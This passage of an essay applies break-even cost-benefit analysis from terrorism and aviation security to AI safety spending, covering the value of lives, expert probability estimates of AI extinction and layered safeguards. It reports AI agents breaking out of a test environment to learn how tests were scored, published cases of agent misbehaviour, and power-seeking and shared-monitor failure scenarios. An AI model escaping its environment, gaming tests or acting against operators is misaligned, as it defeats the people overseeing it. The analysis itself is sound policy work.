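The calculation values a year of life at 6 years of average consumption. With an added risk of 0.81 percent and 14.5 years lost per victim, the formula gives a simple share of 70.5 percent of a year's consumption. At the assumed rate of declining utility, the corrected share is the simple share divided by one plus that share, which is 0.705 ÷ 1.705, or 41.3 percent.

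We can extend the same correction to extinction risk. Jones estimates that the remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption, and this figure replaces the last two terms in the formula.

| Risk of death removed | Share of one year's consumption, simple formula | Share after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 180% | 64% |
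| 1 in 10 | 1,800% | 95% |

The corrected share approaches 100 percent but never passes it, so nobody has to pay more than they have. The correction makes a large difference if someone thinks the risk is 10 percent, but almost none if they think it is at the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000.

The corrected amounts are still very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that a society would give up at least 70 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Smaller disasters also justify large sums. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) put the value of avoiding major pandemics at 10 percent or more of annual consumption, partly because pandemics can also cause a severe economic contraction.

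### Whose lives to count

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. If foreign lives count equally, the loss from extinction is about 24 times as large, and the break-even probability falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 480,000. The American government has some precedent for counting harm to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included it in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.

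The value of a statistical life rises with income, so estimates from poorer countries would be lower. But American agencies do not use a lower value for poor Americans, mainly because they think it would be unfair, and the same reasoning can support using $10 million for foreign lives.

Anyone who counts foreign lives in the loss must also count them in the opportunity cost, which gives the skeptic a strong reply. Mueller and Stewart cite immunization and nutrition programs that save a life for roughly $1,300, a rate at which $75 billion would save about 56 million lives. AI safety spending that reduced the risk by 45 percent would save as many only if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 64 (extension). The immunization and nutrition programs would run out of lives they could save at that price long before they had spent $75 billion, so the comparison is fairer for the first few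 billion dollars than for the whole sum.

Counting future generations changes the loss far more. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives a rough figure of 10<sup>17</sup> lives over the next billion years, ten million times the number alive at any one time. It counts them on the grounds that there is no good reason to favor an unknown person alive today over an unknown person born later. At $10 million per life, the $75 billion would break even if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 6 trillion a year, equivalent to one extinction in more than 400 times the age of the universe (extension).

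The same paper raises a difficulty with counting future lives. If future people never exist, the loss of their lives is "a cost to whom?" Shulman and Thornley make the more practical objection that voters would not put up for long with a government that gave future lives their full weight. Such a government would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people now for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut Social Security and medical care to build self-sustaining underground colonies.

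"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes valuing future generations only by what living citizens would pay for their sake. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. This approach limits the sum and fits the rest of the test, which also values lives by what living people will pay. Its weakness is that future people have no say in the value placed on them.

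In one version of his calculation, Jones takes a middle course by adding a single future generation the size of the present one. He values each of its members' lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40 years old. This triples the loss and raises the best level of spending in his model from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

### Extra weight for dreaded deaths

People may care more about avoiding some kinds of death than others. Mueller and Stewart double the value of a life lost to terrorism, citing a study by Robinson and colleagues, but the study is more cautious. Robinson and colleagues recommend a value of $6.5 million and say that dread and uncertainty might raise it, "perhaps by a factor of two at most."

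The evidence for doubling is mixed. Only one of the 15 surveys in the study dealt with terrorism. In that survey, the economist Kip Viscusi asked 1,108 Americans to choose between policies that would save different numbers of people from different causes of death. Vanderbilt Law School reported that they valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, but no more highly than preventing one from a traffic accident. At the other extreme, a Japanese survey found that people valued lives lost in nuclear power disasters 60 times as highly as lives lost to the routine effects of burning fossil fuels. Robinson and colleagues thought those respondents had paid too little attention to how unlikely a nuclear disaster was.

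Mueller and Stewart think officials in charge of public safety should be roughly risk neutral, which means treating a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. They add the economic effects of fear, such as canceled trips and closed businesses, separately, which is a sensible way to avoid counting fear twice. This works less well for extinction, because there would be no survivors whose fear could affect the economy.

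The case for extra weight is stronger when the probability is unclear, as it is with AI. Three of the surveys suggest that people will pay more to avoid a risk when they do not know how large it is, though at most about twice as much. Shulman and Thornley would also put a higher value on preventing deaths from engineered pandemics, because these deaths are more unpleasant than those from sudden accidents. British and American authorities have recommended a similar adjustment for cancer deaths.

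Doubling the value of each life affects the loss estimate for extinction more than the one for terrorism. Deaths account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from 9/11, so doubling the value of a life raises the total by a tenth. The extinction estimate counts only deaths, so the same change doubles the loss and lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 41,000. Counting foreigners or future generations would change the result far more.

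### When the loss could justify anything

A skeptic can object that anyone could win this argument by imagining a larger loss. Mueller and Stewart saw officials do this with terrorism. In 2008 Michael Chertoff, then secretary of homeland security, called the struggle against terrorism a "significant existential" one. Mueller and Stewart thought that if people accept such language, nobody will ask what the protection is worth.

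*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, considers whether a court should stop a particle collider that might destroy the Earth. It values each human life at $5 million, or about $34 quadrillion for the population at the time. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth is then an expected loss of $34 billion, enough to rule out almost any physics experiment. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is $34,000. Since the loss is the same in both cases, whether the experiment should go ahead depends only on the probability.

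One way to avoid such results is to use a lower value of life when the probability is very small, as the judge Richard Posner did in his analysis of catastrophes. The article rejects this because a life is not worth less when the threat to it is less likely. That seems right, since the formula already multiplies by the probability, and lowering the value of life as well would discount for the low probability twice.

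Schneier, the security analyst, adds that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Similarly, someone could argue that slowing AI would leave people without the medicine to stop a deadly pandemic. The size of the loss is also no reason to spend money on AI risk rather than on asteroids or supervolcanoes, since extinction would be an equal loss whatever caused it.

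These are good reasons not to let the size of the loss settle the matter, but it still belongs in the calculation. Someone who dismisses extinction because the number is absurdly large makes the mistake of probability neglect in reverse. The formula works for any finite loss, so a critic who thinks the result is too high has to show that the estimated probability or risk reduction is too high.

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost up to $400 billion over ten years. They think the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even when they value each life at only $7 million, leave out foreigners, and reduce the benefit by 7 percent for each year of delay, they estimate that the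 measures are worth $646 billion.

Critics will find little to object to in how this calculation values the loss. Its weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley call plausible but do not fully defend. The $75 billion example is also weakest in its assumption about how much risk the spending would remove. To call the money wasted, a critic who accepts that it would remove 45 percent of the risk has to argue that the annual chance of extinction is below 1 in 20,000. A critic who thinks it would remove only 1 percent can accept an annual chance as high as 1 in 500.

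## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Critics and defenders of AI safety spending can agree on how much would be lost in extinction and still disagree about whether the spending is justified, because they assign extinction different probabilities. Analysts can estimate the risk of most terrorism from the record of past attacks. But nuclear terrorism, like an AI catastrophe, has never happened, so estimates of its probability have come mostly from expert judgment. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

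### Death counts and insurance premiums

The simplest estimate divides the deaths in an average year by the population. Mueller and Stewart used this method to put the annual risk of being killed by terrorists in the United States at one in 3.5 million. The result depends heavily on which years are included. With their figures, the annual risk is one in 4 million for 1970 to 2016, but one in 101,000 for 2001 alone, almost 400 times the risk in the years since. Terrorists killed 3,463 people in the United States from 1970 to 2016, 2,982 of them in 2001.

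Their other estimate, based on insurance premiums, put the yearly chance of a terrorist attack on a particular large property below one in 30,000. An insurer that charges less than it expects to pay out will lose money, so the premium sets an upper limit on the probability of a loss.

That figure probably understates the chance of an attack. Most bombs damage only part of a building. If a typical attack destroyed a tenth of the property, the same premium would imply a chance ten times as high. The federal government also shared insurers' losses after 9/11, so premiums did not have to cover the full risk. The U.S. Treasury noted that terrorism insurance had become cheaper while insurers had this federal backstop. In the years after the attacks, companies in Germany paid more than twice as much as American ones for comparable coverage.

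There may be no insurance premium for the worst attacks. The political scientist Graham Allison (2018) recounts in *Nuclear Terrorism* that the investor Warren Buffett forbade his companies to insure against nuclear terrorism.

### How surprising 9/11 was

A better method for rare events uses the sizes of all past attacks to estimate how often a huge one should occur. Clauset and Woodard (2013) did this in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, using 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They first removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, so that it would not influence the estimate of its own probability. The largest remaining attack killed about 500.

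They then fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least 10 people, because the frequency of huge attacks depends on this upper tail. One curve was a power law, in which the probability of an attack with a given death toll is inversely proportional to that toll raised to the power 2.4. Under this curve, attacks at least ten times as deadly are only about 25 times as rare. Human heights have a much thinner tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else.

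The curve gives the chance that any one deadly attack will be as large as 9/11. The chance of at least one such attack among many is then:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance per attack)<sup>number of attacks</sup>

With the power law, the chance is about 1 in 37,000 per attack, or 30 percent over 13,274 attacks. To allow for luck in which attacks occurred, Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation on 10,000 random samples from the data. They also tried two other curves that fit the data about as well.

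| Curve | Chance per attack | Chance of at least one 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Power law, starting point of the tail also estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% | – |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of 9/11 was no statistical fluke, but the risk they estimated was still too low to justify the spending that followed. They put the chance of an attack that large at 11 to 35 percent over 40 years, or about 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year, worldwide. The extra American security spending would break even only at a rate of about five such attacks every six years. The data come from a world that already had some security, so the chance without it would be higher. But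 even if security had been stopping 19 out of every 20 attacks of this size, without it there would have been at most about one every five years, a quarter of the break-even rate (extension).

The forecasts in the last column assume that terrorists would keep carrying out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007. With 400 attacks a year, the three curves give a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack as large as 9/11 in the decade, and with 10,000 they give a 64 to 94 percent chance. No attack that large took place from 2012 to 2021.

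All these estimates assume that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same. Clauset and Woodard thought this assumption was unlikely to hold in the long term, partly because technology changes. A curve fitted to bombings and shootings is little help in estimating when terrorists will first get an atomic bomb.

### The nuclear forecasts

In a 2004 book, Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack in the coming decade was "more likely than not" unless governments did much more to prevent one. Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, put the risk higher, at 20 percent a year. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, cited two lower estimates, both of 29 percent over ten years. One came from a mathematical model by Matthew Bunn of Harvard, and the other was the average in a 2005 poll of security experts.

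A 29 percent chance over ten years is about 3.4 percent a year, just above the rate at which the extra security spending would break even against a bomb that did $5 trillion in damage. A person who accepted that figure and assumed the target would be American could have called the spending worthwhile.

No terrorist nuclear attack has happened. Mueller and Stewart calculated that Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year implies a 91 percent chance of an attack over the eleven years to 2018, and wrote that "Allison's time is up, and so is Garwin's." In a chapter published by the Cato Institute, Mueller traced such warnings back to 1946, when J. Robert Oppenheimer said that three or four men could smuggle bomb parts into New York and destroy the city. In 1995 Allison predicted nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of that decade unless governments made a determined effort to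 stop it.

Mueller estimated the probability by listing 20 steps that a group would have to complete, from obtaining the uranium to setting off the bomb, and put the chance of completing them all at worse than one in a million. That chance is about one in a million if each step has a 50 percent chance of success, but one in 87, roughly 12,000 times higher, if each has an 80 percent chance. Allison objected that some of the steps were unnecessary and that a group would have completed others before it tried to get the uranium. These are good objections to the precise figure, but a long list of obstacles is still a reason to expect most attempts to fail.

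The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear smuggling contained 18 confirmed cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. James Moore, in a review also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, calculated that the uranium in those cases totaled 8.5 kilograms, while a simple bomb needs 40 to 50. He concluded that Allison had given too much weight to what terrorists wanted and too little to the obstacles they faced. Allison pointed out that nobody had reported the material missing in any of the 18 cases before the authorities seized it, so other thefts may have gone unnoticed.

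Allison's best argument was that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. In the 1960s, John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Mueller treated this as another failed alarm. Allison replied that Kennedy's fear led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries below ten.

He was less convincing when he wrote that the consequences are so terrible that it hardly matters whether the chance is 1 percent or 20 percent. The difference matters a great deal for a large budget, because the benefit is 20 times as great at 20 percent. He may be right about a cheap measure, such as better locks on a uranium store, which could pass the test at either figure.

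### How much a quiet decade shows

Allison bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur by the end of 2014. He was happy to lose, but he still defended the forecast. He argued that if a coin has a 51 percent chance of landing heads, one toss that comes up tails is almost no evidence about whether the 51 percent was right. He thought it would take a lifetime of decades without nuclear terrorism to show that he had been wrong.

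Bayesian updating gives a more exact answer. It is a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person is evenly divided between Allison's view, that the chance of an attack in any decade is 51 percent, and a skeptic's view, that it is 1 percent. The chance of a quiet decade is 49 percent if Allison is right and 99 percent if the skeptic is. After one quiet decade, the person's confidence in Allison's view should be:

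(0.5 × 0.49) ÷ (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 33 percent

A second decade without an attack lowers confidence in Allison's forecast to 20 percent. Over the two decades, the person's own estimate of the chance of an attack in the next decade falls from 26 percent to 18 percent, and then to 11 percent. Allison was right that one decade proves little, but people can set a budget without proof. The evidence against Garwin's forecast is much stronger. If the chance of an attack were 20 percent a year, there would be only a 9 percent chance of eleven years without one, so confidence in his figure should fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent.

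Allison's 2004 forecast also applied only if governments took no significant new action. But governments removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and closed or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors. The proportionality test requires the probability of an attack without the measure. Allison estimated that probability, so a decade without an attack while the measures were in place cannot refute his estimate. Melley (2017), in a third article called *Nuclear Terrorism*, reported that experts had debated for years why no attack had occurred, without reaching a consensus.

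Any forecaster whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. Allison's next forecast was a fairer test, because he made it after reviewing what governments had done. He put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, a figure he said came from his gut. That decade also passed without an attack.

Years without a catastrophe are good evidence against high estimates of the yearly risk but weak evidence about low ones. The public has used AI chatbots widely since late 2022, and four years without a catastrophe are enough to reject, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 50 percent. Rejecting a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000, the break-even figure for extinction, would take about 60,000 such years (extension). Anyone who claims the risk is higher or lower than that figure therefore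 needs other evidence.

### Whether a shock is a sign of things to come

"Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's name for an event that almost nobody expects and that has enormous consequences. Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, argue that people tend to see such an event as the first of many, when it is more likely to be an aberration. After 9/11, American intelligence agencies were certain that a second, worse wave of attacks was coming. It never came, yet years later about 75 percent of Americans still thought an attack with large loss of life was likely soon, about as many as in the days after 9/11.

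They also argue that an event's consequences depend mostly on how people react. In 1985 terrorists blew up an Air India plane that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadian. Relative to population, Canada lost almost as many people as the United States did on 9/11. It tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, but did not go to war.

An attack like 9/11 may be a rare product of the same process that produces small attacks, rather than a harbinger or an aberration. Clauset and Woodard's results support this possibility. If so, another such attack would eventually come even though attacks were not getting worse.

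Mueller and Stewart's argument works for terrorism largely because terrorists have not become more capable. Mueller and Stewart found remarkably little innovation in terrorists' weapons and methods since 2001, apart perhaps from the use of vehicles. They expect anyone who predicts far worse attacks to explain why. Someone who predicts far worse harm from AI can give part of that explanation, because AI systems improve every year and a failure that did little harm in one system could do much more in a later one. But they would still have to show that greater ability brings greater danger, since the same progress may also improve defenses.

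Their view of historical change may even favor concern about AI. They think that most important historical changes, such as the rise of democracy and longer life expectancy, came gradually and that people hardly noticed them at the time. On that view, the steady growth of AI's abilities is better evidence about the future than any single dramatic incident. The warning about harbingers is still useful for governments, which may respond to an AI accident with expensive rules against that specific accident.

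### Where the probabilities for AI come from

The most widely quoted estimates come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5 percent, both with no time limit and when the question covered only the next 100 years, which suggests that many respondents were not thinking carefully about time.

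Another group answered a version that asked only about outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. This narrower event should be less probable, but the median answer was 10 percent. Either the wording affected the answers or the two groups held different views. An error of that size makes little difference to a measure that passes the test by a factor of 100, but it could change the result for a measure close to the threshold.

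Skill at building AI may not make someone an expert on its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals may all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, ran a tournament with 89 "superforecasters," people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various threats. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, but the gap hardly narrowed.

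A structured model breaks the catastrophe into steps, as Mueller did with the atomic bomb. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each of these a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had come true:

- It becomes possible to build AI systems that can plan and act with great skill by 2070 (65 percent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
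- Systems that would not seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that would (40 percent).
- Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage (65 percent).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 percent).
- The loss of control is a catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. A reader who disagrees can at least see which step to dispute. The method has the same weakness as Mueller's 20 steps, because small changes in each number make a large difference to the product. If each of Carlsmith's six figures were a fifth lower, the result would be about 1.3 percent.

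The table converts these estimates to a yearly chance by assuming the risk stays constant, but most people who worry about AI expect the risk to rise as the systems improve.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
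| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or a similar loss of power within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |
| Carlsmith | Catastrophic loss of control by 2070 | 5% | 1 in 950 |

The lowest estimate almost equals the break-even probability of 1 in 20,000 for a $75 billion program that removes 45 percent of the extinction risk. If the program removes only 1 percent, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 450, which is higher than all four estimates. These forecasters presumably expected people to take some precautions, so their estimates would be higher for a world without precautions.

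Estimates for misuse can be more concrete. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts did not expect AI to be that good until after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model already was.

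If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. The 1.2 percentage points of added risk that the experts attributed to AI then amount to an expected loss of $12 billion a year (extension). A safeguard that halved this added risk would pass the test if it cost less than $6 billion a year.

### Whether such numbers are too unreliable to use

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject the use of these estimates. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a tested theory of how the event comes about, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgment,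 which they think makes a feeling look like a measurement.

They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster can estimate tiny probabilities. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 will almost never lose many points for the error. They think governments need better grounds than such estimates before restricting what people may do.

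This skepticism differs from that of Mueller and Stewart, who wanted officials to state more probabilities and complained that the Department of Homeland Security described the likelihood of an attack only in words such as "high," "imminent" and "persistent." The National Research Council committee that reviewed the department also found the opposite fault, a pattern of "trusting numbers that are highly uncertain."

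The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. An official who rejects the $75 billion program is acting as if the yearly chance of extinction were below the program's break-even point. Break-even analysis makes that assumption explicit but does not show whether it is true, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risks, which is one of the rules for acting without probabilities.

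Kapoor and Narayanan have become less skeptical of AI technology than of probability estimates for its risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect people and organizations to adapt slowly, which would determine how quickly AI has effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

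Forecasts about AI's progress, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be scored within a few years. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, scored 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

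Mueller's lesson from failed alarms does not carry over simply to AI, because the nuclear forecasters overestimated the danger, while superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress more than any other group. Superforecasters also gave the lowest estimates of extinction in Karger's tournament. Their record on AI progress is a modest reason to give that low figure less weight, since a person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will not kill everyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, it found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risk.

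### Near misses and company reports

The incidents of 2026 provide another kind of evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July and found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

These cases are mainly evidence about the middle of Carlsmith's chain. They greatly weaken the argument, which skeptics could make before 2026, that no AI system in practical use had escaped its operators' control and attacked anyone. A person who gave that argument weight should raise their estimate for that step. The cases are much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which the damage grows until people cannot stop it, because OpenAI's agents caused no mass deaths and people found out what the agents had done.

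A long enough list of incidents, ranked by harm, might one day allow an estimate like Clauset and Woodard's. Nineteen cases that one company chose to publish are far too few, and the systems change from year to year. As with the 18 uranium cases, people will also disagree about what the list leaves out. A skeptic can point out that the total harm is small, but a worried reader can ask how many incidents nobody noticed.

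AI companies are in the best position to estimate the risk, but their safety frameworks generally do not state a probability of catastrophe. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead list dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and describe the protections the company will add when a model has them. This avoids forecasts that nobody can check and gives staff specific abilities to test for.

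Companies that describe the overall risk tend to use words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its operators' wishes as "very low, but not completely negligible." One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, which fall on opposite sides of the break-even figure of 1 in 20,000.

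## How much a safety measure reduces the risk

When two measures address the same threat, the probability and the loss are the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on what each costs and how much of the risk it removes. For example, whether AI has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of killing everyone does not affect which of two safeguards is the better buy. Almost nobody has measured how much AI safety measures reduce the risk. Aviation security is the best example of how to estimate risk reduction, because Mueller and Stewart did so several times with different methods.

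### Cockpit doors and air marshals

*Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (Stewart and Mueller, 2008) compares two measures meant to prevent a repeat of 9/11. Hardened cockpit doors keep hijackers away from the controls, and air marshals are armed officers who travel among the passengers. The doors cost airlines about $40 million a year, including the extra fuel needed to carry them. The marshals cost about $900 million a year, roughly a fifth of which was revenue airlines lost by giving them free seats.

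The Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport security, listed 20 layers of protection. Fourteen of them, such as intelligence work and passenger screening, operate before boarding. Stewart and Mueller assumed that these 14 together removed 50 percent of the risk. They divided the other 50 percent equally among the cockpit door, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, or 16.67 percent each. But marshals flew on at most about one flight in ten, so Stewart and Mueller reduced the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

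Stewart and Mueller also assumed that, without any of this protection, terrorists would repeat 9/11 once every ten years and kill an average of 300 people a year. The cost per life saved is then:

- cockpit doors: $40 million ÷ (300 × 0.1667) = $800,000
- air marshals: $900 million ÷ (300 × 0.0167) = $180 million

American regulators usually accept up to $10 million, so the doors pass easily and the marshals fail.

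The equal split was a guess, and Stewart and Mueller tested it by trying other assumptions. If the layers before boarding removed 80 percent of the risk, the doors would cost $2 million per life saved and the marshals $450 million. If passengers and crew never fought back, the figures would be $533,000 and $120 million. Even if marshals were the only protection and never failed on the flights they covered, they would cost $30 million per life saved. The doors would fail the cost-benefit test only if they removed less than 1.33 percent of the risk.

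The ranking therefore hardly depends on the guesses. It follows mainly from the difference in cost and the small share of flights that carry a marshal, both of which outsiders could estimate fairly well. The assumed 300 deaths a year do not affect the ranking, because both calculations use that number.

### Crediting each layer with what it adds

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, replaced the equal split with a reliability model, which engineers use for systems with several safeguards. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. If the layers work independently, the analyst can multiply the chances of getting past each one:

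chance of stopping an attack = 1 − (1 − r<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − r<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − r<sub>n</sub>)

Here each r is the chance that one layer stops an attacker who reaches it. Stewart and Mueller assigned a 10 percent chance to each of the 11 layers before boarding, which gives a 69 percent chance that at least one of them stops the attacker. They assigned 5 percent to passengers, 10 percent to the crew, 1 percent to other police officers who happen to be aboard, and 75 percent to the cockpit door. By these figures, all the layers together stop 93 percent of hijackings.

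Air marshals would stop 10 percent of the hijackers who got past every other security measure. Only about 7 in 100 hijackers would get that far, so the marshals would remove less than 1 percent of the original risk.

The model also covers two cheaper measures. One is a secondary barrier, a light gate that the crew close across the aisle whenever the pilots open the cockpit door in flight. The other is a program that trains pilots to carry guns. The table shows how often an otherwise successful attack causing $50 billion in losses would have to occur for each measure to break even. A "point" is 1 percent of the risk that would exist with no security.

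| Measure added to the existing layers | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | 1 in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | 1 in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year |
| Barriers, twice the budget for armed pilots, a quarter of the budget for marshals | $357.5 million | 6 points | 1 in 8 years |

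Rounding makes the marshals look more effective than they are in Stewart and Mueller's best estimate, which was 0.6 points. At that figure, the marshals would break even only if there were four such attacks a year. In the combined package, restoring their full budget would cost another $900 million a year and reduce the risk by about 0.1 points more. Cheap measures should come first because each one leaves less risk for an expensive measure to remove.

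*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) applies the method to a bomb that a passenger carries aboard. Stewart and Mueller had little data on most of the 18 layers, so they chose a phrase for each, such as "probably not" or "chances about even," and converted it to a percentage (25 and 50 for these two). Two of the layers are luck. The bomb may be defective (35 percent), or the aircraft may survive the explosion (50 percent). By these estimates, the layers together stop 93 percent of attempts by an organized group.

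Each layer's contribution is the amount by which the total risk reduction falls when that layer is removed. Removing the air marshals lowered the total by 0.07 points. With one attempted bombing every six or seven years and a loss of $25 billion, each dollar spent on marshals yielded two cents of benefit from protection against bombings.

The returns diminish quickly. Israeli officials interview every passenger, and a marshal travels on every flight. Stewart and Mueller estimated that copying these measures would raise the American figure from 93 percent to between 97 and 98 percent. Israel spends about ten times as much per passenger, so the United States would have to spend roughly $90 billion more a year.

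Removing one layer at a time is the right way to judge a single cut, but it can mislead anyone planning several. In the bomb model, the layers' separate contributions add up to only about 23 points, although together the layers reduce the risk by 93. Checkpoint screening fails the test when every other layer is in place, because it returns 15 cents per dollar spent. If it were the only layer, it would stop about a third of bombers and return $1.40 per dollar by the same calculation. A government that cut every failing layer at once would lose much more protection than the individual results indicate, so it should recalculate after each cut.

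Likewise, if an AI company trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and then adds a system to monitor its answers, the monitor reduces the risk only by catching dangerous answers that the training lets through.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently is harder to defend for AI than for airports. Stewart and Mueller thought it mostly held in aviation, where a dog's ability to smell explosives doesn't depend on whether a marshal is aboard. AI safeguards may share a weakness, for example when one copy of a model checks another copy's work. Three safeguards that each miss one in ten cases would together miss one in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same cases.

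### Attackers who move to softer targets

Stewart and Mueller also modeled how bombers might adapt to airport security. An organization might trick an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, who would get past the intelligence services, the police and the no-fly list. That lowers the share of attempts stopped from 93.1 to 88.6 percent. But the bomb would then need a timer or a pressure trigger, which makes it more likely to fail and brings the share back up to 91.2 percent. If an airport employee hands over the bomb beyond the checkpoint, the attackers' chance of success rises from one in 15 to one in 9.

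The most sensible adaptation, they thought, was to give up on airliners and attack something else. So a measure that reduces the risk to airliners by 93 percent reduces the overall risk from terrorism by less. When a measure diverts an attack, its benefit is the loss it prevents at the first target minus the loss at the second. That is nearly the whole loss if a bomber switches from an airliner to an empty office, and nothing if the switch is from one shopping mall to a similar one.

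For attackers who would do equal damage elsewhere, the correction is simple:

net risk reduction = share of attacks blocked × (1 − share of blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere)

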